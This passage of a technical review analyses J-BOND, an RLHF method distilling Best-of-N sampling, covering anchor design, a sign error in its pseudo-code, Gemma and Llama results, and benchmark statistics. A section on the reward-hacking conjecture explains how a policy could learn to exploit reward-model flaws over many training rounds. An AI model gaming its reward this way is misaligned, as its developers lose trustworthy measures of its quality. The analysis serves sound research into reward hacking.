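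The moving anchor predates J-BOND. In WARP, which Sessa co-wrote and which appeared a month before BOND, Ramé and colleagues used a moving average of the policy as the anchor in the KL penalty of standard RLHF. They cite earlier uses in preference optimization, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. On Gemma 7B, their moving anchor gave a better reward/KL trade-off than a fixed one. With a fixed anchor and the same KL strength of 0.1, the reward levelled off at about −0.62. With a fixed anchor and a strength of 0.01, the reward matched the moving anchor's while the KL was low, but then levelled off at about −0.46. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. Ramé and colleagues explain that a moving anchor gradually loosens the constraint, and that averaged weights often make a better model to learn from than the latest ones.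 In J-BOND, the anchor also generates the answers that the policy imitates.

Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B with γ = 0, using either a moving-average anchor with η = 0.02 or an anchor they replaced every 50 steps. The anchor moves at roughly the same speed under both settings. The reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the KL rose significantly more slowly with the moving average, so the moving average gave the better trade-off. This is likely because averaging removes some of the random movement in the weights that adds KL without adding reward.

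In experiments on Gemma 2B with γ = 0, the reward rose faster as η went from 0.01 to 0.05 and 0.1. The reported results for this comparison include only the reward, so they don't show whether a faster anchor worsens the trade-off. With η fixed at 0.05, raising γ from 0 to 0.5, 1 and 2 slowed the policy's movement away from the reference policy and improved the trade-off. A developer who can run more training steps therefore has a reason to set γ above zero.

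*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) analyses how a policy and its moving-average anchor move together. Its equations imply that, once the gap between the two has settled, the policy moves at a fraction η/(η + c) of the speed it would have without the KL penalty. Here c is the learning rate times the KL strength times how sensitive the policy's output is to its weights. If c is 0.05, the fraction is 17% at η = 0.01, 50% at η = 0.05 and 67% at η = 0.1. Raising η therefore speeds the policy up, while raising γ increases c and slows it down. Both effects agree with the Gemma 2B results, although the analysis assumes a slowly changing gradient and leaves out J-BOND's forward term and its Adam optimiser.

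Zhang and Ba also argue that on long reasoning tasks, the KL penalty for each token should depend only on that token's own drift. WARP and J-BOND use the difference in log-probability for the whole answer, which penalises each token for the drift of all the tokens after it. Zhang and Ba found that this didn't help on reasoning or tool-use tasks. J-BOND's Gemma experiments used conversational prompts, so they don't show whether its version of the penalty would work for long reasoning.

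### A reversed sign in the printed algorithm

The pseudo-code for J-BOND appears to contain a sign error in the extra KL term. The objective that Sessa and colleagues state is to minimise the Jeffreys divergence plus γ × KL(π || π_anchor). This KL has the same form as the backward KL, with the anchor in place of the Best-of-N distribution, so its gradient does too:

∇KL = E[∇ log π(y) × (log π(y) − log π_anchor(y))], with y drawn from the policy

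Zhang and Ba give the same formula. To reduce the KL, the optimiser must step against this gradient.

In the July 2024 preprint, Sessa and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the expression and add it, with weight γ, to the forward and backward gradients. Those two gradients have the right signs for minimising the divergence, so the extra term has the wrong sign. In the ICLR version, they remove the minus sign from each of the three terms and multiply the sum by −1 instead, which gives the same result.

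An example with two answers confirms the problem. If the anchor gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and the policy, using a softmax, gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the KL gradient on the first answer's logit is +0.097. A gradient descent step lowers that logit and moves the policy back towards the anchor. With the printed sign, the step raises the logit and moves the policy further away.

The extra term would also counteract the KL penalty inside the backward term. At β = γ = 0.5 the two would cancel, and at larger γ the net effect would push the policy away from the anchor. In the Gemma 2B experiments, larger γ instead kept the policy closer to the reference policy, so those experiments probably used the correct sign and the error is only in the printed algorithm. A correct implementation based on either version needs the sign of the extra KL term reversed.

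## Results on Gemma models and how far they reach

Sessa's team tested J-BOND mainly on Gemma, Google's family of models with downloadable weights, at 2 and 7 billion parameters, aiming to produce a better conversational assistant. They started from a reference policy already fine-tuned on conversational prompts, scored answers with a large reward model from earlier work, and set β to 0.5. They compared J-BOND with other algorithms only on Gemma 7B. They don't identify the prompts or the reward model, so outsiders can't repeat the runs exactly.

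### The comparison with REINFORCE

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with standard RLHF, which used the raw score as the reward and a fixed reference policy. They trained the RLHF policy with REINFORCE on two answers per prompt, using each answer's return as the baseline for the other. They tried penalty strengths β_RL of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

The REINFORCE results depended heavily on β_RL, as a stronger penalty lowered the KL but also the reward. J-BOND, with η = 0.02, kept gaining reward as its KL rose steadily, and it had a better reward/KL trade-off than all four REINFORCE runs.

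Sessa and colleagues also present J-BOND as more convenient, because it doesn't need a fixed regularisation strength. A single run passes through a range of KL values, and a developer can pick a checkpoint afterwards. But the developer still has to choose η, γ and the stopping point, and the stopping point now largely determines the KL, as β_RL did. The paper doesn't give the value of γ for this comparison.

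J-BOND also generates more answers per prompt than REINFORCE (three rather than two). This could contribute indirectly to its higher reward at the same KL, because a third sample would have made the REINFORCE gradient less noisy, and noise can add KL without adding reward.

Sessa and colleagues don't compare J-BOND with PPO or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. This gap is smaller than it looks because, in earlier work they cite, REINFORCE with a sampled baseline outperformed PPO, and methods that generate fresh answers during training outperformed those that don't.

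The more important missing baseline is Best-of-N itself. None of the Gemma experiments compares J-BOND's answers with the best of N answers from the reference policy, so they don't show which N a trained Gemma model is equivalent to. They also don't show how much a J-BOND policy would gain if Best-of-N sampling were applied to it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a different kind of training for developers who can generate several samples per answer. It keeps Best-of-N at inference and trains the model for it, and the model learns to mix its best answers with more diverse ones.

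### Where the gain comes from

J-BOND differs from the REINFORCE baseline in its reward, its anchor and its forward KL term, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. The ICLR version narrows this down with a second comparison, against vBoN, the backward-KL method of Amini and colleagues, which requires a fixed N. Sessa and colleagues ran their own version of vBoN, with J-BOND's two-sample reward, at N = 4, 8, 64, 128 and 512. J-BOND again had the better reward/KL trade-off.

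Together with the β sweep, this gives four kinds of run on Gemma 7B:

| Run | Reward | Anchor | Forward KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Raw score | Fixed | No |
| vBoN, re-implemented | Two-sample | Fixed | No |
| J-BOND, β = 1 | Two-sample | Moving | No |
| J-BOND, β = 0.5 | Two-sample | Moving | Yes |

The last run had a better trade-off than all the others. It differs from J-BOND at β = 1 only in the forward term, so that term probably helps. No run combined REINFORCE with the raw score and a moving anchor. A moving anchor alone improved standard RLHF in the WARP experiments, so much of J-BOND's advantage over REINFORCE could come from the anchor.

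The comparison also disadvantages vBoN more than it seems. The two-sample reward penalises only answers that lose to both comparison answers. In J-BOND, such defeats stay common because the anchor improves along with the policy. In the vBoN runs, the comparison answers always come from the original reference policy. A trained policy rarely loses to both, so the penalty rarely applies.

The size of the problem follows from the objective. With KL strength 1/(N − 1), the best policy for the two-sample reward is

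π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × 16^(−(N − 1)(1 − p(y))²)

If each individual answer is improbable, this policy at N = 512 would lose to both reference answers about once in 2,800 prompts, or once in 22 batches of 128. The rest of the time, the reward gives it nothing to learn from. The target is also weaker than Best-of-512, since it beats a fresh reference answer only about as often as Best-of-66 does. The original vBoN avoids both problems because it uses many samples per prompt. Sessa and colleagues had good reason to avoid drawing that many samples, but as a result they compared J-BOND with a modified vBoN.

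### Benchmark scores

To test whether a better reward/KL trade-off also produces better answers, the ICLR version compares J-BOND with REINFORCE on four public benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), GSM8K (school maths word problems), MATH (competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, mixed reasoning tasks). The paper gives no error bars, so the last column below shows the sampling error estimated from the usual test sizes of 448, 1,319, 5,000 and 6,511 questions.

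| Benchmark | REINFORCE | J-BOND | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 26.6 | 31.2 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 54.2 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| MATH | 26.8 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| BBH | 53.3 | 54.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The GSM8K gap is more than four standard errors, or about 116 extra problems solved, so the choice of questions can't explain it. The gaps on MATH and BBH could easily be noise. The GPQA gap is about 1.5 standard errors, and REINFORCE's score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These estimates treat the two models' results as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, and the MATH gap in particular may be real.

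Sessa and colleagues evaluated several checkpoints of each method and reported the best ones, which inflates the scores. If five checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best score on GSM8K would be about 1.6 points too high on average. This raises both methods' scores, so it can't plausibly explain a gap of 8.8 points, but it could create or hide a gap of one point. The standard errors also leave out any variation between training runs with different random seeds.

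Even the GSM8K result is hard to interpret. The table doesn't include the reference policy, so J-BOND may have improved the model's maths or REINFORCE may have damaged it. Part of the difference may also come from how the models set out their working, since the training prompts were conversational and the gain on MATH was much smaller.

Sessa and colleagues also had Gemini compare the trained models' answers with those of three Mistral AI models, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better). J-BOND averaged 0.36 against Mistral 7B v1, 0.17 against Mistral 7B v2 and 0.07 against the larger Mixtral 8x7B. REINFORCE averaged 0.34, 0.16 and 0.04. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8, J-BOND's largest lead over REINFORCE, 0.03, would need roughly 5,700 prompts to reach two standard errors, and its smallest, 0.01, would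 need about 51,000.

Answer length could also affect these results. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work in which longer answers accounted for much of the apparent improvement from RLHF, and Sessa and colleagues don't report how long the answers were. They write that J-BOND "consistently and significantly outperforms" REINFORCE. It scored higher in all seven comparisons, but three of them reuse the same answers, and only the GSM8K gap is clearly significant.

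### The reward-hacking conjecture

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the BOND reward resists reward hacking because it uses ranks and pushes the policy away from bad answers more strongly. Neither version of the paper tests this conjecture. The Gemma training curves use the same reward model that trains the policy, so hacking would look like progress. The benchmarks are independent of the reward model, but reporting the best checkpoints would hide any decline later in training.

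Part of the conjecture follows from the mathematics. Best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by at most N, however high its score, while standard RLHF has no such cap. At β_RL = 0.1, the optimal RLHF policy multiplies an answer's probability by about 22,000 for every extra point of reward, so one answer with an extremely high score can dominate. J-BOND's target in each round can at most roughly double an answer's probability.

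But J-BOND runs for many rounds. Suppose that one in a thousand reference answers exploits a flaw in the reward model and outranks every answer that doesn't. Best-of-2 returns such an answer 0.2% of the time, Best-of-16 returns one 1.6% of the time, and Best-of-1,024, which corresponds to ten perfect rounds, returns one 64% of the time. Ranking doesn't prevent this, because the bad answers hold the top ranks. The logarithm doesn't help much either. It gives little extra reward for moving from a good answer to the best one, but "good" is relative to the current anchor, so the standard rises as the anchor moves.

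Best-of-N uses only the ranking of candidates, so studies of reward hacking under Best-of-N are direct evidence on whether ranking is enough. The most recent, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), examines robot models that turn images and instructions into movements, with a verifier choosing among N candidates. As N grew, the verifier more often chose candidates it had scored too highly. Choosing at random, with better odds for higher-scoring candidates, modestly raised the rate of safe completion, from 48.7% to 53.0% under one type of prediction error and from 47.8% to 52.2% under another.

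*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a more general result. Under certain assumptions, the true quality of the selected answer can follow only four patterns as N grows: it keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or keeps falling. This helps in deciding when to stop J-BOND. If the policy stays close to the Best-of-N distribution as its equivalent N increases, and an independent measure of quality rises and then clearly falls, further training shouldn't make quality rise again.

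The strongest evidence in J-BOND's favour concerns bounded rewards, which J-BOND uses. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* finds that PPO training becomes more stable when the reward model's score is transformed into a signal between 0 and 1. However, the added stability appeared mainly in PPO's critic, a second network that predicts future reward, and J-BOND has no critic.

A better reward model would address the cause more directly, though probably not completely. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a pessimistic form of Best-of-N, cites earlier findings that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. J-BOND's reward should be less vulnerable than the raw score to occasional extreme errors, but not to systematic errors, which the policy will learn to exploit during long training.

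### Faster WIND and a test on Llama

The closest thing to an independent replication is in *Faster WIND*, a 2025 AISTATS paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. They argue that iterative BOND takes too much compute in practice because every round requires several samples per prompt. This objection applies more to BOND with 16 samples than to J-BOND, which uses three, while their method, WIND, uses two.

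WIND is a form of self-play, in which a model trains by competing against itself. In the two-player game behind iterative BOND, each player maximises the logarithm of its chance of winning. WIND drops the logarithm, which makes the game easier to solve. *Faster WIND* proves that without a KL penalty, the equilibrium that iterative BOND reaches also solves the simpler game. With a small penalty, the two solutions are extremely close. In WIND, the current model writes two answers per prompt, a preference model picks the better one, and a regression step moves the model towards the next policy. Before it reaches equilibrium, WIND lacks the extra push away from bad answers the logarithm provides.

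The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for three iterations, each with 20,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. The baselines were SPPO, another self-play method, and a variant of J-BOND. The benchmarks were GSM8K, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible end to a sentence), MMLU (general knowledge) and MT-Bench (two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10). These are the scores after the third iteration:

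| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-BOND variant | 76.12 | 77.36 | 65.83 | 7.78 |
| SPPO | 74.91 | 80.86 | 65.60 | 7.91 |
| WIND | 77.18 | 79.31 | 65.87 | 8.20 |

WIND scored higher than the J-BOND variant on all four benchmarks. The gap is over three standard errors on HellaSwag but less than one on GSM8K and MMLU. The 0.42-point gap on MT-Bench is weak evidence at best, because that benchmark has only 80 conversations. *Faster WIND* also reports that the J-BOND variant got worse with more iterations, but the paper's results barely support this. From the first iteration to the third, the variant's GSM8K score was unchanged, its MMLU score rose by 0.10, its HellaSwag score fell by 0.34 (within sampling error), and its MT-Bench score fell by 0.08.

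*Faster WIND* doesn't explain how the variant differs from J-BOND. The team adapted SPPO's code and generated answers in three large batches, so the variant probably lacks an anchor that moves after every step, one of the most useful parts of J-BOND on Gemma. The results are decent evidence that WIND is an alternative to this variant that needs less compute, but weak evidence about J-BOND itself.

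### Use in released Gemma models

Sessa and colleagues write in the July 2024 preprint that Google also used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 at 2 and 7 billion parameters, RecurrentGemma (which replaces the standard transformer design) at 2 and 9 billion, and CodeGemma 1.1, a model for programming. As evidence of competitive performance, they point out that Gemma 1.1 7B beat Mistral 7B v0.2 on safety and instruction following. Those two models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning, so the comparison is weak evidence about J-BOND. The ICLR version omits this passage.

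Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning phase based on "improved versions of BOND", WARP, and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. The report doesn't explain the improvements. One likely reason for changing the method is that Gemma 3 was also trained on maths problems with known solutions, where an answer is either right or wrong. J-BOND's original reward would suit these problems poorly because it penalises a wrong answer only if both anchor answers are right. On a problem that the anchor solves 10% of the time, it would penalise only 1% of wrong answers.

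Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0% on MATH, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 2 27B. But Gemma 3 also had different pre-training, a large teacher model to imitate and several new kinds of reward. Google DeepMind credits the post-training recipe as a whole and doesn't measure how much BOND contributed.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says only that post-training was similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode that lets the model reason before answering. It doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm.
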